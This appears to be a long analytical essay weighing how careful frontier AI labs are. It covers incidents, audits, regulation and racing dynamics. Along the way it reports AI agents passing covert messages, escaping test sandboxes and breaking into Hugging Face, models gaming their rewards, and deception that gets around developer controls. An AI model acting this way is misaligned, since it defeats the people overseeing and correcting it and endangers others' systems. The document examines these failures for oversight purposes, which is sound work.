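Meta's chatbot rules are the clearest failure of care, because writing a rule against romantic conversations with children takes no technical skill. Several departments had approved a rule allowing these conversations, and it was still in place four months after a newspaper had warned the company about the behaviour. Meta acted quickly once a reporter asked about the rules, but it deserves little credit for that because it only had to delete a few passages.

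Any company could make one bad change to a chatbot's instructions. The most damaging thing about the Grok incidents is that xAI made a second after promising to review such changes. Either it had not put the new review process in place, which would be careless, or the process didn't work. A failed process might reflect a lack of skill, but it is not difficult to test new instructions on a few hundred sample posts before using them.

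Whether OpenAI was reckless depends on what its staff understood in May and early July. If they knew that agents were passing messages through Artifactory and had caused the outage, continuing to run the tests with safeguards off was reckless. If they took the outage for an ordinary fault, the failure was in their monitoring. The final escape is easier to excuse because it used a flaw that nobody had known about. But OpenAI says the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It knew how to catch this behaviour and had not applied that knowledge where its most dangerous models were running.

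The evidence about Anthropic is mixed. It had been worried about the right things. In February it discarded three days of a model's training after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These steps were expensive, and Anthropic took them before any of the incidents became public.

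Anthropic had already described, in earlier system cards, the two faults in its models that it blames for the incidents: recklessness and a habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence. It knew that its models might do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, but it relied largely on a single layer of protection, the set-up of the test environment, and didn't catch that a partner had got this wrong. Anthropic writes of its security drive that what it "missed was evaluations". Checking whether a sandbox can reach the internet takes some staff time and no new science, so this failure looks more like fairly ordinary carelessness than inability. Some of Anthropic's reviewers had also dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms.

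Anthropic acted quickly once it looked for incidents. It announced its first three nine days after OpenAI's admission, and then paused its hacking tests and some of its riskier training. *anthropic has some alignment problems* paraphrased the reason for the training pause as "holy hell have you seen the data we are training on". The company now blocks suspected escapes in real time, and asks partners to verify that a sandbox is sealed before every test. The police tip took two months to come to light, which suggests that Anthropic was much slower to find incidents where it wasn't already looking.

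The police tip dates from July, before most of the fixes, so the October disclosure shouldn't count as a recurrence just because it came later. A new break-in during a test under the new rules would be much stronger evidence against Anthropic. The same standard applies to Meta. It can fairly say that its partner made the mistake, but a lab that sends a model out for hacking tests can check the set-up first, and after August 2026 no lab can claim that it didn't know about the danger.

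### Whether present harms predict how a lab would handle a catastrophe

People disagree about whether failures like Meta's chatbot rules, which had nothing to do with human extinction, should affect a judgement about catastrophic risk. Some think they should, because the same executives decide how much delay to accept for either kind of risk, and whether to listen to staff who bring bad news. A company that needed a reporter to tell it that its rules on children were wrong may also miss subtler problems. On this view, present harms are also the best evidence available, since nobody can observe how a lab handles a catastrophe until it is too late.

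The opposing view is that preventing everyday harms and preventing a catastrophe are too different for a lab's record on one to predict its record on the other. Different staff work on them, and a lab's selfish reasons to prevent deepfakes and harm to children don't apply to a distant catastrophe. A lab might also let small harms through because it is concentrating on large ones. LeCun's argument that societies fix a technology's mistakes as they appear works best for harms small enough to survive.

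The Future of Life Institute's grades from July 2026 are mixed evidence on whether companies that do better on current harms also do better on catastrophic risk. Anthropic led on both, but Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta on current harms and lower on catastrophic risk. The same panel graded all the domains, so its general impression of a company may have made performance in the two areas look more closely related than it is.

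The kind of failure probably matters more than the number of victims. One bad answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of its maker's attitude to catastrophe. Ignoring a warning, or repeating a mistake after promising to fix it, is stronger evidence, because a lab would need to respond well to warnings in any serious emergency. The agent incidents are even more relevant, because capable models running without safeguards got beyond the limits their makers had set, and a catastrophic loss of control might well begin that way.

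By that standard, Meta's chatbot rules should count against it, but less each year. Meta approved them before it had the division that now builds its models or a framework that covers loss of control. If the same habits persist, they are likely to show up in how Meta responds when a model tests badly shortly before launch.

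## Audits, official inquiries and required disclosure

When a model does badly in tests shortly before launch, outsiders rarely see how the lab responds. The evidence is in test logs, internal messages and the memories of the people who made the decision. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, an important question was how OpenAI's staff had interpreted the warning signs in May. Readers of the company's report have only its own account of this, which an investigator could check by reading the messages from May and interviewing the engineers.

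Outsiders can get this kind of information in four main ways. The table ranks them by how hard it is for a lab to keep something from the investigator, starting with the easiest.

| Form of access | What an investigator can learn | What a lab can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Policies the lab hasn't published | Whether staff follow them |
| Testing before release | How the supplied version behaves | Other models, and how the lab uses them internally |
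| Audit of internal practice | Whether staff follow the lab's policies | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Documents and testimony demanded by law | Records the lab would never volunteer | Whatever officials don't think to ask for |

The public doesn't necessarily learn more from stronger forms of scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute can print a company's survey answers in full, while a regulator that collects a company's emails may keep them secret for years.

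If a lab says that the American government tested its model, the public can't tell how hard the test was. Under the government's testing scheme, labs can submit a model to officials up to 30 days before release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). The White House went through the scheme with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August but would not publish it (Fortune, 2026). Tech Policy Press contrasts this secrecy with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where there are published criteria or records that outsiders can eventually review.

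### What an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a lab's safety and security claims and practices, based on deep access to non-public information. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels".

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal documents about it | Some honest mistakes about that system |
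| 2 | Months or more | Safety documents, samples of test logs, records of computing power, staff interviews | Whether the lab ran its tests as described, and how it really makes decisions |
| 3 | Years | Full access to models, and authority to examine any concern | Subtler errors, and some attempts to deceive |
| 4 | Continuous | A full understanding of the lab's systems, hardware and management | That the lab is not hiding anything important |

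Level 1 was the highest level anyone had achieved when the paper was written. One of the first examples of level 1 was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The paper recommends level 2 as the next goal for the leading labs, and says that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. So a current audit might catch a lab's mistakes but would probably miss deliberate deception.

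Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, which could gain influence or income if audits became standard. But labelling audits by depth makes it harder for an evaluator to oversell a shallow one.

The paper argues that auditors should examine a whole company, because an accurate audit of one system can still give a misleading picture of the lab. An audit of ChatGPT alone, for example, would have missed that OpenAI was testing its most dangerous models without the guardrails it uses in its products. Audits also go out of date. An approval of Grok in April 2025 would have become misleading in May, when xAI changed the chatbot's instructions. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

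### Which labs have agreed to audits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to receive all the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

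In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They set no date for the auditors to finish.

The board committee could matter most at Meta, where Alexandr Wang both runs model development and approves releases, because the committee might get information that hadn't first passed through him. Still, Meta's signature is weak evidence of care. The leading American labs all signed, refusing the president in public would have been awkward, and a careless lab would have given up little by signing.

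It would have given up even less if it could choose an undemanding auditor. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the two-page accord.

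Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test its models during training. In 2026 METR examined OpenAI's internal oversight and found gaps, and OpenAI responded to the findings.

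Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies plan to create their own standards body, modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

When a lab lets evaluators in, more of its faults become public, which is another source of disclosure bias. The gaps METR found at OpenAI are worth fixing, but they don't justify ranking OpenAI below a competitor that hasn't been examined as closely.

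### Who decides what evaluators publish

In September Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), the companies feared losing trade secrets.

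Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve new firms' reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports; it usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when the cuts are large.

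It is reasonable to worry about protecting a lab's secrets, but those secrets are often also evidence about its safety. For example, Anthropic treats information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and Brundage and colleagues list both among the things an auditor needs to see.

The negotiators have discussed letting lab staff watch the embedded evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once. Employees may be less frank when a colleague is listening. Keeping evaluators out of a second lab would protect secrets, but it would make it harder for anyone to compare two labs from the inside and could leave labs short of experts. Faculty, which helped Meta write its secret weapons tasks, is now Accenture's AI arm and Anthropic's first embedded evaluator.

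Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, and admitted when it announced the arrangement that evaluation should not work this way. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry, and they want a supervisory body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the lab's permission to do another evaluation, so evaluators' criticism of a lab is more credible than their praise.

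### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can demand documents and testimony without a lab's permission when it investigates business practices that may be unfair or deceptive. Reports of its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic appeared on 30 September 2026, amid scrutiny of security incidents previously unknown to the public (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*).

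*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that in October each company received a 50-page demand for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A spokesperson said that people at other, unnamed AI companies had received demands to testify, and the agency plans to send more.

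The public therefore knows roughly what the FTC asked for but not what it received. US law exempts documents obtained this way from freedom-of-information requests, so most may stay private unless the agency takes a company to court.

Being investigated is weak evidence that a lab is careless. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed more incidents than their competitors, which made them obvious targets. Meta admitted to a similar break-in in August, but the FTC has not named it as a recipient. Politics may also be a factor. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this.

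The legal basis of the inquiry also favours labs that promise little. To prove deception, the FTC compares what a company told its customers with what it did, so a lab that says a lot about safety gives the agency more to check. The FTC can call a practice unfair without a false statement, but it must then show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. This would be difficult to show for a catastrophe that may never happen.

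### What California requires

California's frontier AI law, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If such a developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires it to:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days;
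- publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators were involved;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
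- make no materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether it follows its framework.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that California's law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives officials ways to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues add that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

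The definition of a critical incident is one reason for concern. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and catastrophic harm, which normally means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and presumably did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could have required OpenAI to report it, and lawyers could argue about whether that clause applied. Anthropic blames its own break-ins on a mistaken internet connection and on reckless models, not deceptive ones, so those break-ins fit the definition even less well. Labs may have had no duty to report any of the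 most alarming incidents of 2026 to California.

When a lab reports an incident, the public may never learn which lab it was. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish only an anonymised annual summary.

The publication rules also give labs some discretion. A lab can put the required summary in a model card, so Meta did not necessarily break the law when it released Muse Wonder with a card and promised the full report "soon". A lab must justify a change to its framework, but the law doesn't require it to list what it removed. Meta dropped its promise to "stop development" three months after the law took effect, and described the new framework as more rigorous.

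The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.001% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. A public case brought by the attorney general would probably worry a lab more than the fine.

Whistleblowers have gained some protection, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. Nor can developers use a contract, such as a non-disparagement agreement, to prevent such a report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law doesn't protect warnings to the press or the public.

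### European rules and Meta's refusal

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data, and most must also keep technical documents for regulators. Companies with the most capable models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The act also extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act.

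Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that don't sign it lose the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters (*Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025).

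The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The list doesn't include Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai.

Meta publicly refused to sign the code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the scope of the act, as Euronews (2025) reported. Meta still has to meet its duties under the act. xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter weakens Meta's excuse, because Meta could have done the same if it objected mainly to the rules on copyright or transparency.

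However, signing the code has been a poor predictor of how companies behave. xAI agreed to the safety chapter the same month it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Mistral signed the whole code but, according to the Future of Life Institute, still had no full safety framework ten months later. Both now rank below Meta on the institute's index.

### When every lab has to publish

As laws make safety documents compulsory, publishing them becomes weaker evidence that a lab is careful. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless. If publication is voluntary, and 95% of careful labs publish a framework but only 40% of careless ones do, seeing one should raise the observer's confidence that the lab is careful to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40), or 70%. If a law raises those shares to 99% and 90%, seeing one should raise it only to 52%.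 A missing framework would still be strong evidence of carelessness, lowering the observer's confidence to about 8% without the law and 9% with it. This example suggests that compulsory documents are more useful for identifying the worst labs than for choosing between the rest.

Meta published its first framework before California required one, so publishing it is better evidence of care than keeping one now that the law requires it. The same is true of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published their first frameworks before Meta did.

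A disclosure law can make the public safer even if it makes it harder to tell which labs are more careful. In 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report and faced only criticism from its rivals. If it did the same with a frontier model now, California's attorney general could sue it.

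## Weighing the evidence about a lab from outside

Few people can audit a lab or demand its emails. Everyone else has to judge it from public evidence, much of which is old, secondhand or written by the lab itself. Five steps make that evidence harder to misread:

1. State the claim so that it could turn out to be false.
2. Date each piece of evidence, and discount anything about people or policies that have since gone.
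3. Trace each piece to its original source, and count that source once.
4. Ask how likely a careful lab would be to produce the same evidence.
5. Name something that could happen later and would change the verdict.

### How far a piece of evidence should move an opinion

Someone who begins with even odds (1 to 1) that a lab is careless, and then learns something three times likelier to come from a careless lab than from a careful one, should multiply the odds by 3. That gives 3 to 1, or 75%. Statisticians call the multiplier a likelihood ratio. A ratio below 1 counts in the lab's favour, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence is worthless for this purpose. (All the ratios used here for labs are illustrative.)

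Suppose four friends say that the lab is careless. If each formed that opinion from separate evidence with a ratio of 3, the odds would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1, which is about 99%. If all four had read the same essay, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and the odds should stay at 3 to 1. Real cases usually fall in between. If each friend after the first had also checked a little independently, adding a ratio of 1.2, the odds would be about 5 to 1, or 84%. The newcomer who heard from several friends in 2022 that Meta was reckless needed to know where the friends had got that opinion.

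People also tend to ask only whether the evidence fits their suspicion. Meta let its model break into another company's systems during a test, as a careless lab might well do. But OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents, so Meta's is weak evidence that it is more careless than they are.

### Meta in 2022, 2025 and 2026

People can defend the claim "Meta is more careless than its main rivals" against almost any evidence if they don't define what it means. A testable version is that, over the past year or so, Meta did less to reduce catastrophic risk than each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, counting only steps that require a decision and some money rather than new science. If Meta did as much as even one of the three, the claim is false. Adding xAI to the list would almost certainly make it false in December 2026, because xAI's safety grade in July was about half of Meta's.

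| Date | Evidence, with illustrative likelihood ratios | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | LeCun's scorn for talk of catastrophe (2); release of OPT's weights (1.2); researchers' low trust in Facebook (1.2) | 2.9 to 1 | 74% |
| Late 2025 | Low safety grades (3); rules on chatbots and children (1.5); refusal to sign the EU code (1.2) | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| December 2026 | July's safety grades (2); Meta's higher risk rating for its own model (0.7); Muse Wonder's late safety report (1.5); Zuckerberg's rejection of a coordinated slowdown (1.3) | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |

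Each row starts again from even odds because the claim is about a different period each time and Meta built a new AI division in 2025. This ignores some information, since Zuckerberg was in charge throughout.

In 2022 most forum opinion traced back to Yudkowsky, and his complaint about disdainful leaders probably traced back to LeCun, so it counts as one source however many people repeated it. Its likelihood ratio is only 2 because a careful company might also employ a famous sceptic. OPT gets 1.2 because it was weaker than a two-year-old rival, and the survey gets 1.2 because Facebook's social media business explains much of the distrust. Meta's lack of a safety framework was not evidence, because no other company had one either. A good test to name at the time would have been whether Meta adopted a framework once its rivals had. Meta adopted one about 17 months after Anthropic and before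 any American law required it.

By late 2025 the evidence was better. The AI Safety Index put Meta almost a grade point below Google DeepMind, and AI Lab Watch also placed it far behind all three rivals. These count as one item, with a ratio of 3, because the Index draws on AI Lab Watch's records. That ratio may be too high, since SaferAI rated Meta's framework slightly above Google's. The chatbot rules get a ratio of 1.5 because Meta kept them for months after a newspaper's warning. The Llama 4 leaderboard affair is left out because it was evidence about honesty in advertising. The obvious test was whether the new division would publish bad news about its first model, and it did in April 2026, though 20 days after the launch.

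The July 2026 grades already reflect that report and Meta's new framework, so listing either one separately would count it twice. The other three items in the last row came after the graders stopped collecting evidence. A lenient reader might give the grades a ratio of 1.2 and ignore Zuckerberg's remarks, since he may sincerely believe that labs can act alone, which would give 56%. A harsher reader who gave the grades a ratio of 4 would get 85%. On this evidence, the claim is probably true but not certain.

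Meta could change this estimate fairly soon. If it held back a frontier model because of a bad test result, and outsiders could confirm the reason, a likelihood ratio of 0.3 might be appropriate, which would lower the probability to 45%. If it again released a frontier model before the safety report, this time with its next one, a ratio of 2 would raise the probability to 85%.

### Where the evidence about Meta agrees and clashes

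| Kind of evidence | Meta compared with the three rivals | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statements | Worse: it alone rejects a coordinated slowdown | Agreeing to a joint slowdown costs little until everyone agrees |
| Staff testimony | Better: no researcher has resigned as Coxon did | Meta pursues critics, and may employ fewer worried people |
| Safety documents | Close on content, worse on timing | Meta chose what to publish |
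| Scorecards | Worse on the Index, level with Google at SaferAI | The graders share material and measure different things |
| Incidents | Fewer known break-ins than Anthropic | Nobody knows how thoroughly Meta searched |
| Outside scrutiny | Less than at Anthropic or OpenAI | Scrutiny also brings more faults to light |

The two rows that favour Meta deserve the least weight, because in both of them silence looks like good behaviour. The documents and the Index conflict less than they seem to, because Meta's report on Muse Spark was good by the company's own earlier standard, while the Index compares Meta with companies that have done such work for longer. The case against Meta is strongest when the company is compared with Anthropic and weakest when it is compared with Google, whose framework is about as vague. The table leaves out benchmark scores, which measure capability rather than carelessness.

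### Anthropic's good reputation

A favourable reputation needs the same treatment. In November 2025 a critic argued in a long forum post that Anthropic was "untrustworthy", and a reader objected that the word meant little without a standard of comparison. The objection was fair, because calling Anthropic untrustworthy could mean denying that it is more careful than its main rivals or denying that it keeps its safety promises when they become expensive, and those two claims need different evidence.

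Much of the good reputation dates from Anthropic's first years, when it held back its first Claude model and was behind OpenAI. According to the critic, two early investors and a well-known writer each left talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of capability. Some employees later said this had never been a policy. In March 2024 Anthropic released a model it described as advancing the frontier, and it now leads. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), Mowshowitz says he also had the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier, and that Anthropic must have known people were making major life decisions because of that impression.

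Anyone can check the critics' complaints about Anthropic's safety framework by comparing its versions. The 2023 version required Anthropic to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause, and a later version dropped this requirement. One critic found no mention of the change in the list of revisions. In May 2025, a week before a major release, Anthropic narrowed its promise to protect model weights from its own employees. In February 2026 it dropped the central promise to pause. Hubinger had once told a doubter that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

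Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, defends the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that nobody can predict well enough which commitments will be useful, and that a bad one makes staff follow its letter while neglecting more important work. In his view, Anthropic could not have met the old standard for protecting its next models from hostile states without pausing, possibly for years. He also argues that a pause would not have sent a clear warning, because nine months after Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards against weapons misuse, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, or that it was low. Karnofsky does credit the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse, because it forced many departments to cooperate.

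He may well be right that the new policy is better, but that doesn't help someone who joined or funded Anthropic because of the old one. Mowshowitz makes roughly this point. He thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep the promise, but should still lose trust for having made it.

The critics' evidence also needs to be traced to its sources. Habryka is a source for both the forum post and Mowshowitz's article, so they agree partly because both rely on his testimony, though the published policies don't depend on it.

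The dropped pledge is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic keeps promises that require sacrifice, but little evidence about whether it is more careful than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, since they weakened their pledges too. The same goes for its lobbying. The critic says that Anthropic worked to weaken SB 1047, a stricter California bill that preceded the present law, by asking that the state be able to sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, but also that the other AI companies behaved worse.

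Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute rejects the favourable comparison almost entirely. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she calls Anthropic's safety image a "veneer" used for marketing and says the company attends to distant catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as the use of Claude in fraud. That complaint about priorities is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's rivals prevent more fraud, and the Index's reviewers gave Anthropic their best grade for current harms.

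*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that in Anthropic's long safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evidence Anthropic didn't select, such as METR's findings or the police complaint about the false tip, therefore deserves more weight.

On balance, Anthropic seems more careful than its rivals, though only modestly more so than OpenAI. Its record of keeping promises is poor. Several events could change either judgement. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. A six-week pause during which its other research continued and its shares rose probably doesn't qualify. Lifland quotes Amodei as saying that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop".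 Outsiders can't test that until Anthropic says what would persuade it. Karnofsky has reportedly set out in his own document when he would favour pausing alone, and publishing it would help.

Outsiders can also judge Anthropic by its governance. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to hold the company to its mission by choosing a majority of the board. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* asked the company to publish the trust's agreement and explain how shareholders could change the trust's powers. If shareholders could easily override the agreement's terms, that would be a reason to expect more broken promises.

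*Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* argues that as the race between labs grows fiercer, people should require stronger evidence of good conduct before they trust a lab, because closer scrutiny rewards tactics that a lab can defend if caught.

### Why the labs graded safest are also among the most capable

Six of the companies that the Index graded in July 2026 ranked in this order on safety: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek. They rank in the same order on the capability index that Artificial Analysis introduced in October, except that Z.ai and DeepSeek tied. xAI is an exception, since its model was ahead of Meta's in July but its safety grade was far behind. The pattern still needs explaining, because people often assume that care slows a lab down.

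The simplest explanation is that a rich lab can afford more testers and more safety research, and some of that work also improves the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, so competition should push firms to prevent many kinds of accident, but that firms neglect catastrophes. The July grades fit that fairly well, because even the leaders did badly on existential safety. Causation could also run the other way, since Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it recruit researchers and raise money.

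But money can't be the whole explanation, because Meta had an enormous budget and still finished well behind Google DeepMind. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources reduces the risk of disaster when there are few firms and increases it when there are many. Anthropic's recent sale of shares offers a test. If resources drive safety, its spending on safety should grow at least as fast as its spending on capability.

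A second possibility is that the leading labs simply disclose more. They have more to report, and regulators and large customers ask them to report it. Graders give credit for what they can see. In the comments on the announcement of AI Lab Watch, several readers objected that Google almost certainly had better security than Anthropic or OpenAI, because it had protected valuable data for many years. Stein-Perlman agreed, but didn't know how to measure this from public information.

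Disclosure probably explains a good part of the gap between the leaders and companies such as DeepSeek. It explains less of Meta's, because Meta had published a long safety report and was still 0.69 points behind Google DeepMind. Gray Swan's tests of cheating don't rely on disclosure, and the leaders' best models did far better on them than xAI's Grok 4.7. That suggests a real difference, although one of Google's cheaper models did even worse than Grok. New disclosure laws will provide another check. If low-graded labs catch up once they have to publish, without otherwise changing what they do, the grades were mostly measuring openness.

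The remaining explanation is a halo effect, in which people who admire a company's products think better of everything else about it. Social ties could work in a similar way. A safety researcher complained under the same announcement that AI Lab Watch credited other labs with almost no research on alignment, when Meta had published dozens of papers that it called alignment research. They weren't on the forums that the AI safety community reads. (The researcher didn't think much of the papers as safety work, but saw little difference between them and some of Anthropic's.)

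Blind grading would be the best test for a halo effect. A new panel could grade the companies' frameworks and test results with the names removed, to see whether the leaders' advantage shrinks. Reviewers might recognise some of the documents, but even a partial test would be informative. Google's erratic year allows a cruder test. If its next grade rises after its models recover, while its safety practices stay the same, reviewers are probably rewarding success. For now, a mixture of resources and disclosure seems the most likely explanation for the leaders' advantage, and nobody has measured how much the halo effect adds.

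### Whether conduct matters when every lab is in the same race

Another reader of the AI Lab Watch announcement wondered whether the focus on conduct was misplaced. The site rated OpenAI and Anthropic best for what they did, but the reader thought their position was "really bad for safety" because they depended on AI for their income. The reader contrasted them with Google, which had other businesses that mostly determined the value of its AI staff's shares. Karpf likewise expects any new technology to bend "toward money" unless regulation changes the incentives.

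Gan (2026) quantifies this view in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model has three identical labs in a "takeoff" period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for improving its models. Going faster increases its chance of winning a commercial prize, but also increases the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

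A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. If the labs acted as one, they would accept it for any cut in total hazard (the monthly risks added together) of at least r, the rate at which they discount future profits. Gan sets r at 0.25% a month. For one of N labs racing each other, the cut has to reach

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay. Most of the difference comes from the prize, and none of it from the character of the people in charge.

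In this scenario the three racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that binds all three extends this to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. If just one lab slows down as much as the rule would require, the chance falls only to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from the common rule. The 75% is an assumption Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. If the starting chance is 25% instead, a common rule cuts it to about 4%.

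The same results also support people who think conduct matters. Lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57% would be an extraordinary achievement for one company, though it would have to cut research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, and no lab has come close to that. The model's labs are also identical, and each devotes a fixed 5% to safety, so the model leaves out most of the differences that scorecards try to measure. When Gan raises every lab's safety share to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, even though the labs respond by racing harder.

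The effect of one lab's restraint depends on how its rivals react. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to doing so. In Gan's model with N labs, a small act of restraint slows rivals only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a lab keeps whether or not it wins. That threshold is 3 times for three labs and 8 times for four. If the prize is worth less, rivals speed up. Restraint is therefore more likely to backfire as more labs reach the frontier, as several did in 2026.

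*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can lead firms to release AI too early in order to be first, or to hold back so that a rival discovers the dangers for them.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to reconciling the two sides. It models two firms whose capabilities can run ahead of a steadily improving level of safety, with disaster more likely the further ahead the leader gets. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome, because even a selfish firm would rather wait. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. In that middle range, a lab that lets outsiders see its unreleased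 models therefore makes restraint easier for everyone.

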